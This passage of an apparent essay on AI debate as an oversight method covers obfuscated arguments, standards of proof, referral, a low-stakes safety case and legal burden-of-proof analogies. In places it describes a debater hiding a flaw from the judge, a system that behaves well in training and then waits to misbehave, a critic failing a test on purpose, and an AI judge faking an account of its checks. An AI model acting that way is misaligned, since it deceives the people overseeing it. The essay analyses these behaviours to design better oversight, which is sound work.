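A whole debate may provide no more evidence than one of these checks. In a structured debate, the critic follows a single path through the tree to one leaf. If the argument is obfuscated, the critic "can do no better than random guessing", according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Ten random guesses between two branches lead to one of 1,024 leaves. If a bad argument would have just one false leaf, a debate that ends in a true leaf lowers the probability that the argument is bad from 50% to only 49.98%. Even if 100 leaves are false, the critic has only about a 10% chance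 of reaching one.

The judge could avoid repeats and check all 1,000 steps, but would then need to be extremely reliable. A judge who wrongly faults 1% of true steps would raise about ten false alarms on a sound argument, and would have to investigate each one before trusting the result. Checking every step also removes much of the reason for holding a debate. Barnes and Christiano point out that with enough resources to do this, both debaters could write out their arguments in full, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read every step.

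Failing to find a flaw is evidence for an argument only if the search would probably have found one that was there. If the argument starts with a 50% chance of being bad, and a search that would catch a flaw 90% of the time finds none, that chance falls to about 9%. If the search would catch a flaw only 5% of the time, the chance falls only to 48.7%.

A search can be this good because the argument is short enough to check in full, or because its conclusion is wrong only if many steps are wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the second case. A judge will believe a claim if most of the published papers in a field are correct and support it, and the proposer lists two thirds of the papers as doing so. If the true share is no more than half, at least a quarter of the papers on the list don't belong there. Each random check then has at least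 a one-in-four chance of exposing the lie, so ten checks that find no error lower the probability of a lie from 50% to about 5%.

If the proposer instead lists 50 papers out of 99, a single mistake loses the majority. Ten clean checks of different papers then lower the probability only to about 44%. The judge checks the same number of papers in both cases, but can trust the result only when the proposer claims a comfortable majority.

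A critic can also search well if it understands the argument well enough to go straight to the faulty part. The engineer could test this by hiding known bugs in copies of the billing code and asking the critic to find them. If it finds nine out of ten, its failure to find a bug in the real change is some evidence that there isn't one. The hidden bugs have to be about as hard to find as a real one, though, because easier bugs would make the critic look better than it is.

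### Signs that don't give it away

One possible sign is that the debater's real reason for its belief differs from the argument it gives. The proposer may have decided that the code looked safe long before it wrote down a thousand claims. But Barnes and Christiano point out that honest debaters do this too. An expert often reaches an answer through shortcuts and intuition, and in a debate it has to justify the shortcuts to the judge or give a longer argument that avoids them.

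The honest physics arguments were also long, and a single error would have ruined them too, so neither feature distinguishes an obfuscated argument from an honest one. A judge who rejected every argument with both features would avoid the obfuscated ones but also reject many true claims.

A ban on steps that require solving a famously hard problem, such as factoring, would rule out the RSA-2048 argument but not the physics arguments, which contained only confusing claims about physics.

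The judge might also look at the critic's answers. A reader of the 2020 work noticed that in the puzzle about the ball, the honest debater doubted every part of the argument equally, as someone would if they knew only that the conclusion was false. An honest critic should respond this way to an obfuscated argument, even though it can look like bluffing, because the critic has no reason to doubt one step more than another.

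Experts can sometimes spot a suspicious argument by its style. Barnes told Filan that in a debate about mechanics, she might notice an oddly complicated argument when one based on energy would usually be simpler. In quantum physics, she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like, and most judges are in that position in most debates.

Barnes and Christiano agreed that the obvious next step was for the debaters to argue about whether the argument is obfuscated. They worried that an expert's reason for thinking so might be hard to justify in a debate. After solving many physics problems, an expert may feel that a certain approach will get messy, but the judge can't check that feeling. An engineer reviewing code has a little more power, because they can refuse to merge a giant function and ask for smaller pieces. This helps if the code can be made simpler, but some problems have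 no simple solution.

### How common the problem may be

In a 2025 comment on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes suggested reasons why obfuscated arguments might seldom arise in practice. The first is that her method for building them may not work for every claim. It needs enough subclaims that neither debater can settle, and the debaters may know enough about a subject to settle most of the candidates. This seems plausible for code. A strong model can probably settle many claims about a dozen lines of code, so the proposer may struggle to find enough that it can't settle.

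A comment on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about the theory of debate, makes a similar suggestion. An obfuscated argument has to spread a small chance of error over many leaves. This is easy with prime factors, because the debaters know nothing that would help them guess which interval contains one. In most subjects, facts are connected, and a false story may soon contradict itself. A reply noted that weaker forms of obfuscation are probably common. For example, when someone asks for the best solution to a problem, the proposer can offer the best it has found so far while suspecting that more work would produce a better one. In most such cases, a critic with more computing power can find the better solution and win.

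Barnes's other reason is that honest debaters may usually be able to find a better argument, one that is short and still holds if a few of its claims are wrong. The honest debaters in her experiments may have used poor tactics, and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. In her view, an argument's value depends on how quickly the judge gains evidence about who is dishonest while exploring it. The proposer of the billing change might do better with a few separate tests, each likely to reveal any double charge, than with a thousand claims that all have to be true.

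She also thought exceptions were easy to find. Christiano's example is an AI that learns to translate between two languages without ever seeing a translation. Its translations may be good, but it may have no short argument that a particular one is right. Barnes thought cases like this might be fairly rare.

There is little experimental evidence on whether debaters can reliably produce obfuscated arguments. Barnes told Filan that her team hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" that they can. The team had built some and found them convincing, but it hadn't systematically asked other experts to find the flaws, and the physics trees may have contained mistakes that a fresh reader would have spotted. But Barnes and Christiano noted that AI models might be better at this strategy than people.

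Later experiments have done little to settle the question. In the 2025 discussion, Irving said that they had been too underpowered to detect the problem, and that researchers needed datasets designed to probe it. Barnes wanted experiments that test whether well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate reach the correct answer very reliably. Many experiments test only whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. This takes many debates, so each has to be cheap and shallow, and flaws are harder to hide in a shallow debate.

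Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, came closer to a direct test. They trained small language models, with one to eight billion parameters, to debate reading-comprehension questions under a protocol designed to resist obfuscation. One model broke claims into subclaims and the other estimated how likely each subclaim was to be true, but neither clearly improved with training. The subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou kept the debates shallow, built no set of arguments with hidden flaws and did not measure obfuscation. Their study shows that the protocol is hard to train small models on, but it does not show whether the protocol stops a capable debater from hiding a mistake.

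Jacob Pfau, a debate researcher, suggested a dataset built on questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters, not the judge, would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also valid, so checking each step wouldn't expose the dishonesty. The honest debater would have to argue about which proof is more natural, and the results would show how often it can find an argument that survives small errors. Measuring how often a dishonest debater can hide a false step would require a separate test.

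## Working out how sure the judge must be

After the debate about the billing change, the engineer thinks the change is 55% likely to be safe. Whether that is enough to merge it depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### Deriving the standard from the costs

Suppose a claim has probability *p* of being true. If the judge accepts it, the average cost is (1 − *p*) × C(false acceptance), because accepting does harm only when the claim is false. If the judge rejects it, the average cost is *p* × C(false rejection). Accepting is cheaper when:

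*p* > C(false acceptance) / [C(false acceptance) + C(false rejection)]

The fraction on the right is the standard of proof. Each cost measures how much worse the wrong verdict is than the right one, and the standard depends only on the ratio of the two costs.

If merging a change that overcharges customers costs the company 99 and rejecting a harmless change costs 1, the standard is 99 / (99 + 1), or 99%. If the engineer is 55% sure the change is harmless, merging would cost 44.55 on average and rejecting would cost 0.55, so the engineer should reject it.

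*The Uncertainty of Proof* derives the same formula for juries, following a 1968 article by John Kaplan. The formula also appears in AI testing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling a model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. The model would get one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know", and would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. The penalty is 9 points at a 90% standard and 99 points at a 99% standard.

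### Adding referral

The engineer can also refer the change to a colleague for a full review. Assume for now that the review is always right and that its time and delay count as a loss of 0.5. Merging has a lower expected loss than referral only if 99 × (1 − *p*) is below 0.5, which means *p* is above about 99.5%. Rejecting has a lower expected loss than referral only if *p* is below 50%. Between those limits the engineer should refer, so the change at 55% goes to the colleague, though the expected loss is only 0.05 lower than if the engineer rejected it.

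Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the original version of this rule for pattern-recognition systems, where "reject" means declining to classify, called referral here. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) extends the rule to errors with unequal costs, as in the billing example. The judge doesn't need an exact probability to use the rule. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, if the limit for accepting is 80%, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 88% or 96%.

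If referral costs *r*, the lower limit is *r* / C(false rejection) and the upper limit is 1 − *r* / C(false acceptance). The range between them shrinks as referral becomes more expensive:

| Cost of referral | Reject below | Accept above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 99.5% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 99.1% |
| 0.99 or more | 99% | 99% |

The range for referral shrinks mostly at the lower end, because rejecting a harmless change loses little. When the penalty for referral reaches 0.99, the limits meet and no case is worth referring.

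Referral saves the most when the judge's belief is close to the standard of proof. With a referral cost of 0.5, it saves 0.49 on a change that is 99% likely to be safe. If reviewers can't take every case, they should take that change before the one that is 55% likely to be safe, even though the engineer is less sure about the one at 55%.

### When reviewers are overwhelmed

Reviewers of AI-written code often have more work than they can do. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) reported that the number of open code changes at Apache DataFusion, an open-source project, rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. One account submitted 12 in under three hours. Writing a change with an AI agent had become much less work than reviewing it.

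Suppose a team can review ten referred changes a day but receives fifteen. After 20 working days, 100 changes are waiting, which is ten days' work. If each day of waiting adds 0.05 to the penalty for a referral, the penalty for a new one is 1.0 instead of 0.5, and the engineer should go back to the plain 99% standard. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) models a similar problem on social networks, where the algorithm must balance its own classification errors against the harm from unreviewed posts and the delay from a crowded queue.

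AI reviewers may not clear the backlog. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found that using AI for code review was not associated with less difficulty keeping up.

Busy reviewers also miss things. Anthropic's coding tool can ask its user to approve individual commands, and users approve 97% of these requests. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The blocking rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

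A reviewer that unreliable would make referral pointless in the billing example. At a belief of 99%, where referral is most useful, merging and rejecting each cost 0.99 on average. Referral costs 0.5 plus 0.99 times the share of harmful changes the reviewer misses, so it is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches more than about half of them. A full review of a disputed change should do better than a glance at one command in a test environment. Users turned down 39% of the plans the tool presented for approval, which suggests they pay more attention when the request is rarer and more substantial.

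An AI judge can also refer cases it is unsure about to a stronger AI judge, as in *Trust or Escalate* (2024), where some cases still end with no verdict. One configuration decided 62.1% of cases and agreed with people on 85.5% of those. People disagreed with each other more often about the cases the AI judges declined, so a single human reviewer might not settle them either.

### Rejecting is not always the safe choice

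Rejecting the claim "this change is safe" leaves the old program running. But suppose the debate is about the claim "this change is dangerous", and the judge must again be 99% sure to accept it. The engineer thinks this claim is 45% likely, so rejects it. If rejecting it means merging the change, the same evidence and the same standard lead to the opposite action.

The mistake is using 99% as the standard for both claims. Wrongly accepting "this change is dangerous" keeps out a harmless change, a loss of 1, while wrongly rejecting it merges a harmful one, a loss of 99. The standard for this claim is therefore 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. At 45%, the engineer accepts the warning and leaves the change unmerged, as before.

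The debater who argues for the risky action should bear the burden of proof. Usually this is the proposer, who wants to merge something that the critic wants to prevent. But the critic might argue that the billing program is already corrupted and that the engineer should restore last week's customer records, which would erase a week of payments. In that case, the critic has to meet the high standard. Whoever writes the rules should write down what the engineer will do after each verdict before choosing the default.

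Sometimes doing nothing is riskier than acting. Suppose the live program is leaking customers' card details, and the proposer offers a patch. If the patch is bad and the engineer installs it, payments fail for an hour until the engineer removes it, which counts as a harm of 5. If the patch is good and the engineer keeps it out, the leak continues, which counts as a harm of 95. The standard is 5%, so a 55% belief that the patch is good is more than enough to justify installing it. At that belief, the average harm from installing the patch is 2.25. Referral would have to do less harm than that to be worthwhile, and another day of leaking card details would probably do more. A rule that rejects every stalemate would do the most harm here.

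### One decision or many

The formula becomes less practical as the harm from a false acceptance grows. If a false acceptance would cause irreversible damage a million times worse than the harm from a false rejection, the judge must be about 99.9999% sure. A judge probably couldn't tell from a debate whether a claim had reached that level or only 99.99%.

Changing the decision may be easier. If the engineer can try the billing change on 1% of customers and then undo it, the loss from a false acceptance falls from 99 to about 0.99, and the judge needs to be only about 50% sure. The judge's 55% confidence in the change is enough for a trial, provided the trial would reveal any double charges before the engineer extends the change to everyone.

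Training involves many small decisions, and later verdicts can correct a wrong one. Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". We care instead about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can lose, *k* the delay, in decisions, before training can catch up, and *T* the total number of decisions. He wants the system's total loss to exceed that of a system that does what its developers want by at most a constant times ρ*k*√*T*. The bound on the average extra loss per decision is then proportional to ρ*k*/√*T*, so making 100 times as many decisions cuts it to a tenth. This is useful only if ρ*k*, the damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared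 with everything at stake. Such a bound has been proved only for learning problems simpler than training a neural network, though Christiano expects something similar to hold there.

Situations that are low-stakes in this sense can still be dangerous. Christiano describes a world that gets worse through thousands of small changes, none of which people understand. A judge with a consistent blind spot could allow this, because retraining on that judge's verdicts wouldn't correct the error.

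### A safety case based on average error

Buhl and colleagues use the low-stakes setting to sketch a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a particular use. Their AI research agent works in its sealed data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends out a paper, after which the developer resets the data centre. The safety case makes four main claims:

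1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, so neither debater could do much better with a different policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Because training continues while the system is in use, its error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

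For the fourth claim, the developer has to estimate *Z*, the smallest number of bad actions that could sabotage the research. Buhl and colleagues treat each remaining error as if a hostile and highly competent system had chosen it.

Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in each run and ε is 0.1%, which allows ten bad actions per run on average. If sabotage takes 50 bad actions and they occur independently, the chance of 50 in one run is practically zero. But the same average allows 50 bad actions in one run out of five and none in the other four. The developer therefore needs to know how bad actions cluster as well as how common they are. Resetting the data centre is meant to stop the agent from spreading one plan over several runs, but it doesn't prevent bad actions from clustering within a run.

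If a single bad action can cause disaster, the argument fails. To keep the chance of any bad action in a run of 10,000 below about 1%, the error rate would have to be around one in a million. Continued training would also come too late, since it corrects the system only after the harm. A system could behave well throughout training and wait for one valuable opportunity to misbehave. Buhl and colleagues therefore limit the sketch to low-stakes uses. They hope to extend it by holding debates on possible actions before the agent takes any of them.

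Their preferred protocol gives no answer to questions where small errors could change the conclusion. They count this as safe but unhelpful. That judgment is reasonable when the debate is about a research paper, because the developer can do without the paper, but it would not be reasonable for the patch that stops the leak.

Buhl and colleagues say the overall argument is not strong with current techniques. One large gap is that nobody knows how to guarantee that the debaters have tried the strategies that would earn them the most reward. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for justifying a finished system at deployment, whereas engineers in safety-critical industries use safety cases to manage hazards throughout a system's life. The debate sketch partly avoids this criticism because training and checking continue during use, but it barely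 addresses hazards in the system's original design.

### When the costs or the probabilities are wrong

People often disagree about how bad an error is. According to *Re-thinking the criminal standard of proof*, legal scholars have spent more than half a century trying to base the criminal standard on decision theory and still disagree about how bad each outcome of a trial is. The engineer and the sales manager may disagree just as much about how much harm a delayed change would do.

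In many stalemates, disagreement about how much worse a false acceptance is than a false rejection doesn't change the decision. If the engineer is 55% sure of a change, they should not merge it if a false acceptance is more than about 1.2 times as bad as a false rejection. Someone who puts the ratio at 10 and someone who puts it at 1,000 will both keep the change out. They will disagree about a change at 98%, because the first person needs to be about 91% sure and the second about 99.9%. Such a case is a good candidate for referral, or for a decision by whoever is responsible for the losses.

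Errors in the judge's probability can do more harm. Suppose that only 90% of the changes the engineer rates at 99% are safe. The average loss from merging one of them is then 9.9, ten times what the engineer expects, while the average loss from rejecting it is 0.9. Checking for this error takes a lot of data. Even if the engineer merged 100 such changes without a failure, the true share of safe changes could plausibly be as low as 97%.

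*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that highly confident judgments after a debate were more reliable than others, but they may still be right less than 99% of the time. Chow's rule also depends on accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when the probabilities are inaccurate, the rule no longer gives the best balance between errors and referrals, and that separate thresholds for each class worked better on a set of remote-sensing images.

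An AI judge may also ignore the standard it is given. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, asked 12 versions of small open models factual questions and told them how confident they had to be before answering. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. A judge that often declines to decide may be responding to the wording of its instructions rather than the standard of proof.

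One remedy is to ask the judge only for a probability, correct it using past cases with known answers, and let a separate program apply the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, this worked better than the instruction when Moon based the correction on answers to the same set of questions. When Moon based the correction on one trivia dataset and applied it to another at a threshold of 75%, the results were worse than if the model had never answered. A developer who corrects a judge's probabilities using easy code changes could have the same problem with hard ones.

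Training may eventually make the separate program unnecessary. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports the first successful training of a single model to adjust when it answers according to a target stated in the prompt. However, that target is the average accuracy of the answers the model chooses to give, so a judge can reach 99% while accepting some claims that are much less certain.

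## Who loses a tie in court

A court usually has to give a verdict even when the evidence leaves the judge undecided. Legislators and judges have chosen which side loses when that happens, and they have chosen opposite sides for different kinds of case.

### Producing evidence and persuading the judge

In *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished two duties that lawyers had both called the "burden of proof". A party with the burden of production must present evidence for its claim. A party with the burden of persuasion loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The court took "burden of proof" to mean the burden of persuasion, which is also what the term means in the rules of a debate.

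The burden of production can pass from one side to the other. A Massachusetts court explained in 1833 that the party who needs to prove a fact keeps the burden of persuasion throughout. But once that party has offered enough evidence to support its claim, the opponent must produce some evidence in reply. In the billing debate, the proposer might first offer test results showing that customers pay the right amount. The critic then has to answer with evidence, such as the line of code that releases the lock too early. The proposer still has the burden of persuasion, so it loses if the engineer is unsure at the end.

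A debate's rules could copy this arrangement, but they shouldn't require the critic to produce a specific flaw, since even an honest critic may be unable to find one in an obfuscated argument. The critic could instead produce evidence that flaws in this argument are hard to find, such as its poor score at finding bugs the engineer has hidden. A dishonest critic could fail that test on purpose, so someone else would also have to run the search.

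How often the burden of persuasion matters depends on the standard of proof. Most civil cases use a preponderance of the evidence, which requires the claim to be more likely true than not. By the cost formula, this standard suits cases where the two kinds of error are equally bad. Some civil claims need clear and convincing evidence, and a criminal conviction needs proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Courts generally avoid attaching percentages to these two higher standards.

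Under a preponderance standard, the burden of proof decides only the cases in which the judge thinks the claim is exactly 50% likely. Under a 99% standard, the party with the burden also loses when the judge thinks its claim is 55% or 95% likely. Who bears the burden therefore matters little in an ordinary civil case but a great deal for the billing change.

### Why the party seeking relief usually loses

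Brian Schaffer was a boy with learning disabilities in Maryland. US law requires school districts to write an education plan for each disabled child, and his parents thought the district's plan gave him too little help and put him in classes that were too large. They moved him to a private school and asked the district to reimburse them. After a three-day hearing, an administrative law judge found the evidence close, held that the parents had the burden of persuasion, and ruled for the district. A federal court then decided that the district had the burden. The same administrative judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence in "equipoise", and ruled for the parents.

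In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents. The education law did not mention the burden, so Justice O'Connor started from the ordinary rule that the party seeking relief has to prove its case. The usual reason for this rule is that someone who wants a change should justify it. A district that challenged a plan would have the burden too.

The parents' best argument was that nobody should have to prove facts known mainly to their opponent. O'Connor agreed that schools have a natural advantage in information, but thought the law had dealt with it by giving parents access to the school's records and to an independent expert. Justice Ginsburg disagreed. She thought most parents lacked the knowledge to make an effective case, and that the district, which had written the plan, should have to show that it was adequate.

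Both sides of this argument apply to a debate. The engineer puts the burden on the proposer partly because the proposer wants to change the program, and partly because it wrote the 8,000 lines and knows them best. If the critic has to prove something, such as the need to restore last week's customer records, the rules should first give it the same access as the proposer to the code, the logs and a test machine.

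In *Greenwich Collieries*, the Supreme Court struck down the Department of Labor's "true doubt" rule. The rule favoured the party seeking relief by awarding benefits to injured or sick workers when the evidence was evenly balanced. The case involved two claims that had succeeded under the rule. One came from Andrew Ondecko, who had worked as a coal miner for 31 years, and the other from the widow of Michael Santoro, who had died of cancer soon after an injury at work.

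The court ended it because of the wording of the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 law on how US agencies make decisions. Unless another statute provides otherwise, the Act puts the burden of proof on the "proponent of a rule or order", here the worker or widow asking for benefits. The Act was also meant to make procedure more uniform, which would be difficult if every agency could choose who lost a tie. Three justices dissented, arguing that Congress had meant only the burden of production. The decision is good evidence of what the Act requires, but it hardly addresses whether a sick miner or an employer ought to lose when the evidence is evenly balanced.

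The miners were also helped by a presumption. If a miner had black lung disease and had worked in the mines for at least ten years, the judge presumed that the work had caused the disease unless the other side showed otherwise. A presumption like this settles one recurring question on which evidence is scarce, and leaves the rest of the case to be proved. Similarly, the engineer could presume that an untested safeguard doesn't work unless the proposer supplies a test.

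### Why veterans win a balanced case

Congress made the opposite choice for veterans who claim disability benefits. Under 38 U.S.C. 5107(b), the Department of Veterans Affairs must give the claimant the benefit of the doubt when there is an "approximate balance of positive and negative evidence" on any issue that matters to the claim. Because this rule is in a statute, it fits the exception in the Administrative Procedure Act that the "true doubt" rule did not fit.

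U.S. law gives veterans the benefit of the doubt when the evidence on a benefits claim is about evenly balanced. In the Supreme Court's *Bufkin v. Collins* (2025), Justice Thomas traced this rule to a policy of favouring veterans that began after the Civil War. Justice Jackson, who dissented on another point, added that the rule honours their sacrifices. She also noted that veterans can file claims many years after their service, when evidence is hard to find.

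The word "approximate" matters as much as which side wins a tie. If a 45% chance that the claim is true counts as an approximate balance, a veteran can win with a claim that is probably false. Giving one side every case within a band around 50% has the same effect as moving the standard of proof to the edge of that band.

Someone still has to decide whether the evidence is balanced. Joshua Bufkin claimed benefits for post-traumatic stress disorder. One doctor diagnosed it, two found he didn't have it, and a fourth thought he did but said other doctors might disagree. The department's appeal board gave less weight to the first doctor, who hadn't seen Bufkin's military or medical records. It concluded that the evidence was not in approximate balance, so Bufkin did not get the benefit of the doubt. The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that the next court up should overturn such a finding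 only if it is clearly wrong.

A default verdict gives the judge of a debate the same power, because a judge who dislikes the default can avoid it by reporting a slight lean to one side. The rules should therefore define a stalemate, for example as any belief between 40% and 60%, and the judge should record the belief before learning which side the default favours.

### Trying to decide first

English courts use the burden of proof to decide a question of fact only as a last resort. Lord Sumption observed in a 2018 case about damaged coffee beans that this happens very rarely. The trial judge can usually find some persuasive evidence, however slight, to settle the question.

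But a judge can try too hard to reach a conclusion. *Rhesa Shipping Co SA v Edmonds (The Popi M)*, decided by the House of Lords in 1985, concerned a ship that sank after a hole opened in its hull. The owners could collect on their insurance only if they proved that the policy covered the cause. According to the legal database CaseMine, they blamed a collision with a submarine, while the insurers blamed wear and tear, which the policy excluded. The trial judge found both explanations extremely improbable, or one of them virtually impossible, but felt he had to choose and accepted the submarine. Lord Brandon held that the judge had overlooked a third possibility, which was that the evidence left the cause in doubt and the owners had therefore failed to prove their claim.

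Suppose there is a 15% chance that a submarine made the hole, a 5% chance that wear and tear did, and an 80% chance that the cause was something nobody has thought of. The submarine is three times as likely as wear and tear, but the owners' claim is still probably false.

A judge who asks only which debater has the better case can make the same mistake. If one debater blames double charges on the phone app and the other blames the bank, both may be wrong. The judge should compare each claim with the standard of proof, not just with the other claim. This is easier with one proposer and one critic, because the critic can cast doubt on the proposer's explanation without defending another.

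Mondaq's *Determining causation when the competing explanations as to how an event occurred* illustrates a limit to this principle with a fire involving a Lexus in a garage. Once the judge had ruled out arson, the possible causes were the garage wiring and the car's electrics. Both faults are uncommon, but one of them must have started the fire, so the judge was entitled to pick the more likely one. The debate judge therefore needs to know whether the debaters' explanations cover all the serious possibilities.

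A judge can also stop weighing the evidence too early. In the 2005 case *Stephens and Another v Cannon and Another*, two experts had valued a building that existed only as plans. isurv's *Stephens v Cannon* gives their figures as £1.9 million and £1.5 million. The judge, called a master, thought that preferring either expert would mean setting himself up as an expert too. He therefore relied on the burden of proof, and the claimants lost on the value.

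The Court of Appeal set out when a judge may decide an issue on the burden of proof. As Whitehouse (2021) records in *Burdon of Proof*, the situation has to be exceptional, though it can arise on any type of issue. The judge must also show that they tried to reach a finding, so that both parties can understand why they won or lost. Two years after that ruling, in *Verlander v Devon Waste Management and Another*, Lord Justice Auld reduced the guidance to two points. A judge should use the burden only after examining the evidence and failing to resolve the issue, and an appeal court should step in only if the judge could reasonably have made a finding without it.

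The judge in any AI debate could use the master's excuse, because they always know less than the debaters. Before using the default verdict, the engineer should write down which lines they read, which tests they ran, what they asked each debater, and why the answers didn't settle the matter. An AI judge could write a convincing account without doing this work, so the developer should also check that the tests ran.

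A judge may try honestly to settle a disputed fact and still be unable to. Whitehouse quotes a judge who had to decide who made the down payment on a house. The claimant had not shown himself reliable enough to prove that he had paid, but the judge could not conclude from this that the defendants had paid, because they were unreliable too.

### Juries that cannot agree

Most US criminal trials require a unanimous jury. If the jurors can't agree, the jury is "hung" and the trial ends without a verdict. *Criminal jury verdicts aren't really unanimous* (2013) reports that juries hang in an average of 6–7% of criminal trials nationally, with rates above 20% for serious crimes in some California counties. In Oregon, which then accepted verdicts by ten votes to two, the rate was below 1%.

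Oregon accepted ten-to-two verdicts where other courts would have had a hung jury, so its low rate of hung juries doesn't show that its jurors agreed more often. A developer who asks an AI judge for eight votes on each debate must also choose how many have to match. Requiring six instead of all eight produces fewer stalemates but doesn't make the judge any more certain.

The National Center for State Courts, a US research organisation, studied why juries hang. The study covered 382 cases and examined 46 of them more closely to find the causes (Hannaford-Agor, Hans and colleagues, 2004, *Why Do Hung Juries Hang?*). That smaller sample was too small for statistically significant results. The centre's *Hung juries are they a problem* lists the three most important factors as ambiguous evidence, poor group dynamics and jurors' attitudes about fairness. Each needs a different response. More discussion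 could improve how a group works together, but it can't make ambiguous evidence clear, and jurors who think a law is unfair may already understand the evidence.

US judges often respond to all three with an "Allen charge", an instruction to keep deliberating and try to reach a verdict, named after an 1896 case. According to the University of Cincinnati Law Review's *Boom Goes the Dynamite* (2025), earlier versions typically told jurors in the minority to be open to the majority's views. Critics call it a "dynamite charge" because it can blast a verdict out of a jury without giving them any new reason to agree.

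*Dynamite Charge* describes an experiment that tested this concern. The researchers told 72 mock jurors that they were in a group split three to one, and had them vote and pass notes. After the third round, half of them received the charge. The results supported the hypothesis that the charge makes jurors in the minority feel coerced and change their votes, and encourages the majority to put more pressure on them. Passing notes is a poor substitute for deliberating in person, but it let the researchers separate the effect of the charge from the effect of new arguments.

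Telling an AI judge that it must pick a winner carries a similar risk. The instruction adds no information about the claim, so a confident verdict deserves no more trust than the indecision before it. If several judges disagree, the developer should record their votes before asking them to discuss the case. A changed vote should count for more if the judge can name the argument or test that prompted the change.

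A hung jury neither convicts nor acquits the defendant. According to Versus Texas' *Allen Charge*, prosecutors can drop the charges, negotiate a plea, or retry the case before a new jury, which doesn't break the rule against trying someone twice for the same offence. Like referral, a retrial postpones the decision.

Repeated debates also help the side that can request them. Suppose that debates about a harmful code change end in acceptance 5% of the time, rejection 45% and stalemate 50%. If a stalemate counts as a rejection, the change has a 5% chance of being accepted. If the proposer can instead demand a new debate after every stalemate, and the results are independent, the chance rises to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.45), or 10%. The rules should therefore limit the number of new debates or require new evidence for each one.

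### Scotland's third verdict

Scottish juries used to have three verdicts: "guilty", "not guilty" and "not proven". As Irish Legal News explains in *Scotland's 'not proven' verdict abolished*, "not proven" was an acquittal with the same legal effect as "not guilty". It let jurors express doubt about a defendant's innocence but did not postpone the decision or lead to another trial.

The Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict* announced that new criminal trials would no longer use the "not proven" verdict from 1 January 2026, to make decisions clearer, fairer and more transparent. On the same day, the majority needed to convict rose from eight of the 15 jurors to ten, so nine votes for "guilty" are no longer enough. The Week's *'Not proven' no longer* links the higher majority to defence lawyers' concern that losing the third verdict would disadvantage their clients.

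The Law Society of Scotland's *New laws send criminal justice system into uncharted waters* (2025) warned that these changes were untested. In June 2026, the WS Society's *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* noted that nobody had yet fully assessed their effect. The effect of removing the verdict will be hard to separate from that of raising the majority, because both changes began on the same day.

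An "undecided" verdict in a debate can have the same weakness as "not proven". If the engineer leaves the change unmerged after either "undecided" or "rejected", the label makes no difference to the program. It is still useful if it triggers a referral, changes the debaters' rewards or helps the developer count stalemates. A developer who removes the label should check how the judges who would have chosen it vote instead, because they may not divide evenly between accepting and rejecting.

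### Effects outside the courtroom

The cost formula takes the cases that reach the judge as given. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, argues that the amount of evidence a court requires should also depend on how that requirement affects people's behaviour before any case begins. Requiring less evidence to hold people liable deters more harmful acts. But it also makes innocent people more likely to be held liable, so they may give up useful activities, an effect called chilling. Kaplow finds that the best threshold depends on almost entirely different factors from those behind the preponderance standard.

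Suppose a court fines factories for dumping chemicals, and a certain test result is four times as likely if a factory has dumped chemicals as if it hasn't. If half of the factories that come to court are guilty, a positive result makes guilt 80% likely, and the court imposes a fine. If the fines then deter so much dumping that only one in ten of the factories in court is guilty, the same result makes guilt only about 31% likely. Under a preponderance standard, the fines stop and dumping becomes profitable again. To keep deterring factories, the court may have to fine some that are probably innocent, and it must weigh the deterrence against the honest businesses those fines would drive away.

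In *Schaffer*, the burden of proof may have changed the school district's behaviour. Ginsburg pointed out that the district offered Brian a suitable placement only after the lower court had given it the burden. She thought that having to defend its plans would encourage a district to write better ones. O'Connor replied that districts might spend the money on paperwork and litigation instead, when a hearing already cost a school about $8,000 to $12,000. The timing of one offer is weak evidence, especially since the offer was for a high school with a special learning centre and the original dispute was about middle schools.

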